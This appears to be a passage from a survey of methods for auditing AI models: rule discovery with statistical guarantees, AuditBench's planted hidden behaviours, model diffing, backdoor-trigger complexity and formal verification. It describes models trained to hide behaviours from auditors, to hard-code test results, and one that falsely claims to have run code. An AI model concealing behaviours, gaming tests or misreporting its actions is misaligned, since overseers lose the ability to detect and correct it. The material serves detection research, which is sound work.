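| Self-report with eBH | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
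| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

DISCO found more true rules than even the unfiltered investigator agent. The exception was an image task about when a model can draw accurate mirror images. On this task, DISCO confirmed about one rule per run, while the unfiltered agent confirmed 2.25 of the 7.5 it reported. Madras and colleagues suggest that the proposers guessed poorly because the subject was so unusual.

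The guarantee covers sampling error but not errors by the oracle. If a judge model wrongly marks a quarter of all answers as flattering, the rule "the model flatters users more than 20 per cent of the time" can pass with overwhelming evidence, even if the tested model never flatters. This concern is realistic, since most of the cases that classifiers flagged in the system-card study by Moshood and colleagues were false alarms. A rule may also hold only for the kind of prompts used to test it, and Madras and colleagues leave that question to future work.

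### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

A search with a low false discovery rate can still miss many behaviours. To measure how many it misses, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

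Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The researchers implanted the behaviour by training a model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They discouraged admissions by training every model on evasive answers and also penalising honest answers in half of the models.

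An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The success rate measures how often at least one guess was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. This tool uses a helper model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the target continues outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write these openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activations sometimes helped, but none matched the best prompt-only tools.

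The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and evasive answers, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on demonstrations and penalised for honest admissions. On these harder models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate. Most of the best tool's gains came from the models trained on documents, possibly because continuing plain text resembles their training.

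Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Often the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Other tools distracted the agent. One steers the target's activations towards honesty, but the steered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

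In other runs, the agent saw the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often interpret, pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hard-coded results.

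### Comparing the outputs of two models

When a model has a new version, an auditor can look for what has changed instead of searching for every rule from the beginning. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

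In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar ones, and summarises each group as a rule such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The other method passes all the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' rules were about equally accurate, but the simpler method described the differences in more general terms. For example, it found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens. By a direct count, 13.9 per cent of the preview's answers contained tables, compared with 0.7 per cent of the stable version's.

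Both methods missed the hidden behaviour of a model that researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. They found real differences, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but these were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that the model had never expressed the assumption in words, and that few of the prompts gave it an occasion to do so.

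Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a statistical filter to this kind of comparison. They group prompts by topic, and a language model reads roughly 20 pairs of answers from each group and proposes one difference. A second language model receives the proposed rule and new answers without being told which model wrote them. The rule is validated if it helps the second model tell the two models' answers apart and the result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of rules tested.

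They tried such a comparison on a model with ten edited facts, one of which concerned the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test found almost no change. In free text, however, the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures.

Another test used a model trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 rules proposed from prompts about personality and values passed, but about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects. The model had become vaguer and less accurate in these completions. An auditor who used only the first set of prompts would have found no side effects.

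A validated rule may also be only partly true. Pope and colleagues note that their rules often combine several differences in one sentence, and the second model may rely on just one of them.

A rule that holds for one release may reverse in a later one. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave identical prompts to models released over four years, for a few dollars per model or less. Adding "right?" to the end of a statement made older models more likely to endorse it and newer ones less likely, with changes of up to 32 percentage points.

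### Comparing probabilities and internal features

Some changes affect a model's probabilities before they become noticeable in its answers. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which determines how likely the token is to come next. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a fine-tuned model and its original on ordinary web text, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and list the tokens recorded most often.

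They tried this on a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained again to hide them. The list of tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another belief. It contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Tokens related to some of the other beliefs appeared only with different reference text. For example, Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish.

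An auditor still has to turn the list of tokens into rules and test them, since "chocolate" alone doesn't show what the model does with chocolate. The method also requires access to the original model and to the logits of both models, which outside auditors often lack.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare the internal features of two models, even when their architectures differ. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, learns a single set of features for the activations of both models. Their version reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. To check what a feature does, they strengthen or weaken it while the model generates text.

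One of the features reserved for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. GPT-OSS-20B had an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

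Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with known answers, the new crosscoder found more of the real differences than earlier designs but generally also reported more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm that later tests can remove. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but a feature for American exceptionalism in a Llama model appeared in only four of five.

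*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating such features as hypotheses. Even if a feature for confessing past faults appears only in the fine-tuned model, that model may not use it, and the original model may be capable of the same behaviour without a matching feature.

### Behaviours that the prompts do not trigger

The output-based methods all need prompts that bring out the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. Their auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The auditor briefly trains the model on examples that openly show the behaviour, letting only a small random share of the adjustable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more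 easily than one that doesn't.

They tested this on five models with planted behaviours, such as failing to warn users of obvious dangers. Each model showed its behaviour only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5 per cent of the parameters distinguished all five.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it has not, but none that make it recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. Kane and colleagues trained 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters on each behaviour. This produced 64 per cent of the effect of training all of them for the false claims about code, and none of it for the other two behaviours.

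The result depends on how many parameters the auditor trains, because no model learns the behaviour with too few and every model learns it with too many. The right share of parameters also varied between behaviours, so the auditor needs control models or control behaviours. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Controlling false findings does not control missed ones

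The false discovery rate counts errors only among the rules that a method reports, so a method that reports nothing has a rate of zero even though it misses every behaviour.

A true rule can be missing from the report because nobody proposed it, because the prompts did not include its trigger, or because the evidence was too weak. Suppose the model exceeds 100 words in 30 per cent of its summaries, so the rule that it does so in more than 20 per cent is true. A typical batch of 30 summaries then contains 9 long ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.13 and an e-value of about 1.4. Multiplying the e-values from three such batches gives about 2.7, far below the threshold of 50. More queries would eventually settle this case, but a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear in the sample at all.

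Madras and colleagues compare methods by the number of true rules they find, because nobody can list all the true rules of a real model. The share that a method misses can be measured only for planted behaviours. In AuditBench, even the best tool with ten guesses missed the planted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. An auditor who reports that a search found nothing dangerous should therefore report how often the same search finds similar planted behaviours. That rate may still be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely.

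## Proving that a property holds on every input

For small networks with numerical inputs, a verifier can prove a claim about infinitely many inputs, which passed tests can't do. It calculates with whole sets of inputs instead of single ones, so a finite calculation can cover the whole domain.

### Bounding the example network

The example network, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), never outputs more than 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use this same network to explain how a verifier bounds an output. The verifier first writes each input as a central value plus a symbol that can take any value from −1 to 1:

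x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·a
x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·b

A set of points described in this way is called a zonotope. Weighted sums are easy to calculate, because the verifier just adds up the coefficients:

x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·a + 0.5·b, which lies between 0 and 2
x1 − x2 = 0.5·a − 0.5·b, which lies between −1 and 1

The first unit's input is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing. The second unit's input can have either sign, and no formula of this kind can follow the bend in the ReLU at zero. The verifier therefore replaces the ReLU with a straight band that contains it, and uses a new symbol c for the position within the band. The second unit's output becomes 0.5 + 0.25·a − 0.25·b + 0.5·c, and the network's output is

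1.5 + 0.75·a + 0.25·b + 0.5·c

This is largest when all three symbols equal 1, so the output is at most 3. The bound is sound but loose. A band half as wide would also contain the ReLU and would lower the bound to 2.5, the lowest that any single band with parallel edges can give.

The band causes a false alarm when the auditor tries to prove that the output is at most 2. At the input (1, 1), the symbols a and b are both 1 and the formula allows an output of 3, which would be a counterexample, but running the network on that input gives 2.

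Splitting the problem removes the need for the band. If the second unit is on, the output is exactly 2·x1 = 1 + a, which is at most 2. If it is off, the output is exactly x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·a + 0.5·b, which is also at most 2. The two cases cover every input, so together they prove the true bound.

Branch and bound repeats these steps on larger networks. The verifier calculates a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it runs the network on the apparent counterexample. If the counterexample is real, the property is false. Otherwise, the verifier picks a unit whose sign is undecided, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and repeats the process on each. It stops when it has proved every case, or returns "unknown" if it runs out of time. With n undecided units there can be 2^n cases, and no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

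### Two runs side by side

Some properties, such as monotonicity and global robustness, compare a network's outputs on two inputs. A verifier can check them by bounding the outputs of two copies of the network together, as in the example of the hospital's two patients. This is called self-composition. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* uses it with Marabou, the solver that also proved many of the mined activation rules.

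It is better to bound the difference between the two copies directly than to bound each copy separately, which discards the fact that their inputs are close. Suppose each input of the example network may change by at most 0.1. Each copy's output lies between 0 and 2, so bounding them separately proves only that the outputs differ by at most 2. If we instead follow the difference through the network, each hidden unit's input changes by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4, though the true maximum is 0.2.

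Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, combines this idea with zonotopes. For an input between 0 and 1, it describes the two runs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b
y = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c

The shared symbol a keeps the runs close, while b and c let them differ by up to 0.1. These formulas cover exactly the pairs the property is about. TwoSafe splits the range of a symbol rather than the domain, which produces overlapping parts that still cover every pair. If a verifier cut the domain at 0.5 and checked each half separately, it would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51.

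### Robustness where the network is confident

To allow for decision boundaries, *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties* introduced a version of global robustness that applies only where the network is confident. A classifier's softmax function turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest of these is its confidence. For a chosen distance ε and threshold τ, the property is:

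for all x, y: if |x − y| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(y)

Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a dog, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60 per cent confidence. With a confidence threshold τ of 80 per cent, this pair violates the property. Athavale and colleagues consider that too strict for a system that rejects low-confidence answers or passes them to a person. Their symmetric version adds the condition conf(y) > τ, where y is the changed picture, so a pair counts as a violation only if the two answers conflict and both are confident.

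A classifier with a single input x can satisfy the symmetric version but fail the original, asymmetric one. If its scores for the two classes are x and 0, it is more than 75 per cent confident only when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Confident inputs from different classes are then at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric version fails because the inputs 1.2 and −0.2 are only 1.4 apart and belong to different classes, and the classifier is confident about 1.2.

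### What TwoSafe has proved

TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLU units, while earlier work on this property had handled networks with up to 15. The table gives the lowest tested confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version for ε = 0.001. A lower threshold is a stronger result because it covers more inputs.

| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
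| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 60% | 60% |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 70% | 60% |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 60% | 60% |

TwoSafe proved every result for the largest network, used for activity recognition, without splitting and usually within seconds, perhaps partly because it was trained with a technique known to make verification easier. The deeper ACAS Xu network was harder. Proving the symmetric version took 2,838 splits at a threshold of 99 per cent and 168,798 at 60 per cent. The second proof took 6,914 seconds, just within the two-hour limit.

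These guarantees are narrower than the word "global" suggests. In the activity network, a change of 0.001 is only 1/2000 of each sensor's range. When Athavale and colleagues allowed a change of 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the symmetric version only at 90 per cent and above, and it found a real counterexample at 60 per cent. In the ACAS Xu proofs, three of the five inputs vary over only a small part of their range.

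A proof can also be vacuous, because the property holds trivially if no input in the domain reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach it and found some for every network except ACAS Xu, so their ACAS Xu proofs, which were the most laborious, might be vacuous. An auditor should ask for at least one input that reaches the threshold, and for evidence that the confident answers are correct, because a classifier that gives the same confident answer to every input is perfectly robust.

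### Splitting on the difference between runs

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, present SABRE, a verifier that splits cases by which of the two runs gives a unit the larger input, rather than by whether the unit is on. This directly tightens the bound on the difference between the runs, which is what the property is about, though some approximation remains.

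SABRE was tested on 817 problems, using networks with 305 to 9,518 units. An existing tool that calculates bounds without splitting solved 115 of them. SABRE solved another 204, while two versions that split on individual units solved another 93 and 98. About 60 per cent of the problems remained unsolved within the time limit.

On CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, SABRE solved 23 additional problems, while the two alternatives solved 28 and 31. It fell behind almost entirely on the problems that allowed the smallest difference between the two images. On those that allowed the largest difference, SABRE solved eight and the alternatives solved four each.

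For the image networks, the domain was also a small box around one chosen image, in which no pixel could change by more than 12/256 of its range. The verifier compared all similar pairs inside the box, but the result does not apply to other photographs. In this respect it resembles a local robustness proof, so an auditor who reads "global robustness" in a report needs to check which inputs the domain covers.

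### Invariants for recurrent networks

With the sorting function's loop invariant, checking one pass was enough to reason about any number of passes. A recurrent network is also a loop, because it updates its stored values at every step. The older way to verify one is to unroll it into an ordinary network with a separate copy for each step. For a speech recording with hundreds of steps, this makes the network hundreds of times larger.

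Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use an invariant instead. In their example, a network stores one value m, which starts at 0. At each step it reads an input x between −3 and 3, outputs ReLU(m + x), and stores the result as the new m. The property to prove is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. A suitable invariant is that, at the start of step t,

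m ≤ 3(t − 1)

The invariant holds at step 1, when both sides are 0. If it holds at the start of step t, the new stored value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at the start of the next step. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, so it never exceeds 15 over five steps.

To automate the argument, Jacoby and colleagues build an ordinary network that represents a single step, with the stored value and the time as extra inputs. It has only one more unit than the original, however many steps the property covers. They then run a solver on this network to check that each step preserves the invariant and that the invariant implies the property.

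The hard part is finding the invariant. For example, m ≤ 2(t − 1) is too strong because one large input violates it, while m ≤ 4(t − 1) is true but too weak to rule out an output of 19 at step 5. Jacoby and colleagues fill in templates to produce a candidate, then strengthen or weaken it depending on which check fails. Daikon works similarly, but here the solver proves the invariant. On speaker-recognition networks, the method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

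The method applies to simple recurrent networks, and Jacoby and colleagues left more complex ones to future work. A language model also runs in a loop when it generates text, but it carries forward the whole text so far. This text grows with every step, and a short list of numerical bounds can't describe it.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

Methods that use bounds and splits work through a network's arithmetic. Researchers who know how the network does its task may be able to skip most of that arithmetic. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one-layer transformers with a single attention head, which read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 151 trained models differed only in their random starting point and were right on 99.92 per cent of sequences on average.

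The model has about 16.8 million possible input sequences, so a computer can prove its accuracy by trying them all. Its mechanism is also known. The attention head multiplies the weight it gives a number by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge lets a proof group sequences together. One proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so its result is still a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy over all sequences. Other proofs use more of the explanation and check even less:

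| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Group sequences by three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the weight matrices | about 2 million | 61.0% |

Some equally short proofs gave a lower bound on accuracy of less than 0.001 per cent, which is too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues identify the main reason as noise, meaning small parts of the calculation that follow no pattern anyone has found. The errors from this noise largely cancel out in practice, but a proof can't rely on that, so it has to add up their worst possible effects. The total can grow quickly as one component feeds into the next, which is a discouraging sign for models with dozens of layers.

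*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs, as a way of judging explanations, with three other interpretability methods. It rates compact proofs as promising because they take many of those criteria into account. For example, a wrong explanation of a network would lead to a weak bound or a long proof. This is a good reason to pursue the method, but it doesn't show that the proofs work on larger models.

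A high average accuracy would also not be enough for an auditor looking for a trigger, because a single sequence can be a trigger. With a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent, the proof still leaves open what the model answers on nearly 800,000 sequences.

### Building the property in

Since proving things about a finished network is hard, some researchers design networks that make the proof easy. One way to guarantee monotonicity is to allow no negative weights, but this would exclude the example network, which is monotone despite having one. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) presents a more flexible method, which adds two very simple models to a large network. These models calculate a lower and an upper limit for the values in the large network's last hidden layer, and any value outside the limits is clipped. The verifier can then ignore the large network and check only the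 two simple models and the final weighted sum.

During training, a solver searches for pairs of inputs that could violate the property, and the training process penalises the model for them. Training continues until the solver proves that no such pair exists. Francobaldi and colleagues report models trained for monotonicity, fairness and global robustness, and the solver completed this proof for all of them.

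One experiment measured how much accuracy SMiLE models lose in exchange for guaranteed robustness when classifying whether a handwritten digit is a zero. On unaltered images, an ordinary network was 99.6 per cent accurate. The SMiLE models were 98.8 per cent accurate when the guarantee covered pixel changes of up to 0.01, and 95.9 per cent when it covered changes of up to 0.1. Under an attack that changed pixels by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 66.8 per cent for the ordinary network and 92.2 per cent for the SMiLE models.

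At that level of change, the SMiLE models gave correct answers, certified against any attack, for 90.6 per cent of images. That is close to what a model would score by always answering "not a zero", which would be right about 90 per cent of the time with perfect robustness, because only about a tenth of handwritten digits are zeros. CROWN-IBP, a method designed specifically for robustness, reached 99.0 per cent, but it trains for robustness only around the training images and has to check each new image separately. It took 11.2 seconds to classify and check the test images, compared with 0.03 seconds for SMiLE. For fairness, the SMiLE models were about as accurate as unconstrained ones.

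In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead build networks from two-input logic gates, such as "and" or "exclusive or". Training determines which operation each gate performs. The trained network is a logical formula, so a standard solver for such formulas can compare two copies of it directly.

Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and made predictions from tables of personal data, such as credit records. For each network, the solver searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which changing only a person's sex or ethnicity never changed the prediction. It succeeded within eight hours for every network except the larger ones trained on German credit data. Kresse and colleagues also checked that some input reached each threshold they found, which rules out vacuous proofs. They describe the networks' accuracy as competitive,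 but each number in the data must first be sorted into one of at most 20 ranges. This is acceptable for someone's age but would lose a lot of detail in other data.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide guarantees of this kind. In its proposal, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm or, in some cases, an estimate of that bound that becomes more reliable with more computation.

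Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't justify enough confidence. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on the assumption that the system will meet similar inputs in use, which fails if the system can recognise a test or if the world changes. A million miles of safe driving by an autonomous car may be weak evidence of safety once other drivers get used to such cars and behave more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present situation with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

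Today's largest models are far too big to verify. TwoSafe's record is 500 units, while a large language model has millions, along with attention layers that don't suit these methods. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls the ability to scale an essential criterion for any such method, and by that criterion a direct proof about a language model is still a long way off.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as applying to a whole system, including its other software and hardware, which offers a way around the problem. Developers could leave the model unverified and place a small, verified program between it and the world. For example, a few lines of code can stop an agent from sending data after it has read a file, and a proof about those lines holds whatever the model does. But this protects only against harms that the small program can detect, and it could not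 determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

One objection is that nobody can define harm formally. Bollig describes the same difficulty with an animal classifier. If someone could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, there would probably be no need for a neural network. Robustness and fairness avoid this difficulty because they only compare a network's answers with one another. The bridge analogy is weak here too, since everyone agrees on what it means for a bridge to collapse.

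Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to formalise, but point out that theoretical definitions of harm and causation exist and that engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They also suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of specifications learned from data. The suggestion about particular settings is convincing, since ACAS Xu has such a specification and a medical pump or a power grid could have one too. A learned specification is less reassuring, because it is a trained model that may be wrong in unusual cases, and a guarantee based on it would include its mistakes.

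The world model raises a similar problem, since a proof about the car also depends on assumptions about other drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include more possibilities than will really occur. This keeps the guarantee sound, but it has the same drawback as the band in the example network. If the world model allows other drivers to do almost anything, the verifier will raise false alarms about safe cars, and splitting the problem can't remove them, because the extra possibilities are part of the assumptions.

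## Limits set by complexity, undecidability and planted triggers

Verifiers can need thousands of splits for a network with a few hundred units. Better software almost certainly cannot remove the need for this much work if it must give exact answers about arbitrary networks. Complexity theory describes how fast the work must grow. Results from logic and cryptography show that some questions about behaviour cannot be answered by any general method, while others have no general method that uses a feasible amount of computation.

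### NP, co-NP and the next level

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input. A method counts as fast if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

The standard example of a harder question is satisfiability, which is whether a logical formula, such as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. With n variables there are 2^n choices, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. But a "yes" answer is easy to prove by giving a choice that works, such as a true and b false for the formula above.

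NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and co-NP is the class whose "no" answers have such proofs. Whether a network behaves acceptably on every input is typically a co-NP question, because one bad input proves the answer is "no".

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every question in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP or co-NP, though nobody has proved it.

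The next level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for all z, some condition holds?". The search for a trigger has this form. Even when a trigger has been proposed, checking that it works on every input is a co-NP question, so a "yes" answer has no obvious short proof. Questions that begin with "for all" and continue with "there is" are on the same level.

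### A network as a formula

Wurm shows that the pattern of "for all" and "there is" in a property limits how hard the property can be to decide. The argument starts from a single ReLU unit. If its input is z and its output is y, then either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. Putting together one such statement per unit describes the whole network. For the example network, with hidden units u and v, the statements are:

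(x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and u = x1 + x2) or (x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and u = 0)
(x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and v = x1 − x2) or (x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and v = 0)
f = u + v

This formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. It never multiplies two unknowns, because the weights are constants. The claim that the output is at most 2 becomes "for all x1, x2, u, v and f, if these lines hold and both inputs are between 0 and 1, then f ≤ 2".

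Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of deciding such sentences depends on how often they alternate between "for all" and "there is". Deciding a sentence with only "for all" is in co-NP, and deciding one with "there is" followed by "for all" is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Wurm points out that this theorem classifies the complexity of a whole family of properties at once, while verification researchers had been proving similar results one by one.

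### Why noninterference is co-NP-complete

Two inputs with the same public part and different outputs prove that noninterference fails, so checking noninterference is in co-NP. Wurm shows that it is co-NP-complete by a reduction from satisfiability.

Take a formula with m clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause joins three terms with "or", and each term is a variable or its negation. The network has one input z for each variable a, and calculates two values from it:

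- for "a", 2(z − ½), limited to the range from 0 to 1;
- for "not a", 2(½ − z), limited to the same range.

At z = 1 these values are 1 and 0, and at z = 0 they are 0 and 1. At z = ½ both are 0. The network adds the three values in each clause, caps each sum at 1, and adds the capped sums to get a total M.

If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of clauses that hold. Other inputs never give a higher total than the one we get by rounding them to 0 or 1, so M can reach m only if the formula has a solution. A last unit calculates

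g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

If the formula has no solution, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. If it has a solution, g is 1 at that solution and 0 when every input is ½. The network is therefore constant exactly when the formula has no solution.

If we treat every input as secret, noninterference requires the output to be the same for all inputs. This holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast test for noninterference would also be a fast test for satisfiability.

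The same network g shows that checking monotonicity is hard. Add an input t between 0 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(g − t). Wherever g is above 0, this output falls as t rises, so the network is monotone (non-decreasing) in t exactly when the formula has no solution. A similar construction works for counterfactual fairness. Checking any of the three properties is co-NP-complete, as is checking that a network's outputs stay within given limits. Existing verifiers can therefore check all three once someone has translated them into checks on output limits.

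### Triggers are one level harder

For triggers, Wurm assumes that the auditor knows which inputs the trigger occupies and which class it should force, and that each of those inputs can take only finitely many values. The proof splits the formula's variables into two groups and lets the trigger set the first group to 0s and 1s. The network outputs the target class whenever M is below m − ½, which means that at least one clause fails. A trigger is then a setting of the first group that makes the formula false for every setting of the second. Deciding whether such a trigger exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

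Therefore, no method can answer every trigger question with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are the same. Practical detectors such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically through candidate triggers and test each one. Wurm's result shows that some search of this kind is unavoidable.

Many detectors let the candidate trigger take any real value, because this makes gradient-based search possible. As a result, they can find a trigger even when no trigger made of 0s and 1s exists. For example, a network that encodes the formula "u or not u" has no such trigger, because the formula is true for both values of u. At ½, both terms are 0 and the network outputs the target class. Wurm suggests that this might explain why detectors often reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. The explanation suits text better than photographs, because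 a pixel usually has 256 brightness levels, and the level closest to ½ would also force the target class in this network, so the trigger would be real.

| Question about a ReLU network | Pattern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can any input produce an output in a given region? | there is | NP-complete |
| Do noninterference, monotonicity or counterfactual fairness hold? | for all | co-NP-complete |
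| Is there a trigger with values from a finite set? | there is, for all | complete for the second level |
| Do two populations of inputs produce similar sets of outputs? | for all, there is | at most the second level |
| Can a small fault in the weights cause a bad output? | there is | as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations |

In the last row, the weights are also unknown, so each unit multiplies two unknowns and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. Wurm proves that this question is hard even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time, and that it stays hard under tighter limits on the faults. The question matters for analog chips, which store every weight slightly inaccurately.

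### What this means for trained networks

Worst-case hardness covers all networks, including many that nobody would train. The network in Wurm's proof encodes a logic problem in its weights, and trained networks may be much easier to check. The solver that checked the logic-gate networks, for example, solved most of the satisfiability problems it was given. Short triggers can also be easy to check for. If a trigger occupies one pixel with 256 possible values, 256 calls to a verifier are enough.

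Wurm cites a 2026 proof by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, exact verification stays hard even after small random changes to every weight. Hard cases therefore aren't limited to contrived networks with precisely arranged weights. The theory doesn't predict how long verification will take for a particular trained network, and the only way to find out is to try.

### Language models and transformers

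Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study whether a prompt can make a language model reveal a secret. They limit the length of the prompt and use a fixed program to decide which outputs count as leaks. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, certifying that no prompt within that limit causes a leak is co-NP-complete.

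The question becomes harder if the model samples its answers and the auditor wants to certify that no prompt causes a leak with more than, say, 1 per cent probability. Even for one prompt, an exact answer requires counting the random choices that lead to a leak. If the auditor can assume that the true probability is well above or well below the limit, they can instead check a suspicious prompt by sampling many answers.

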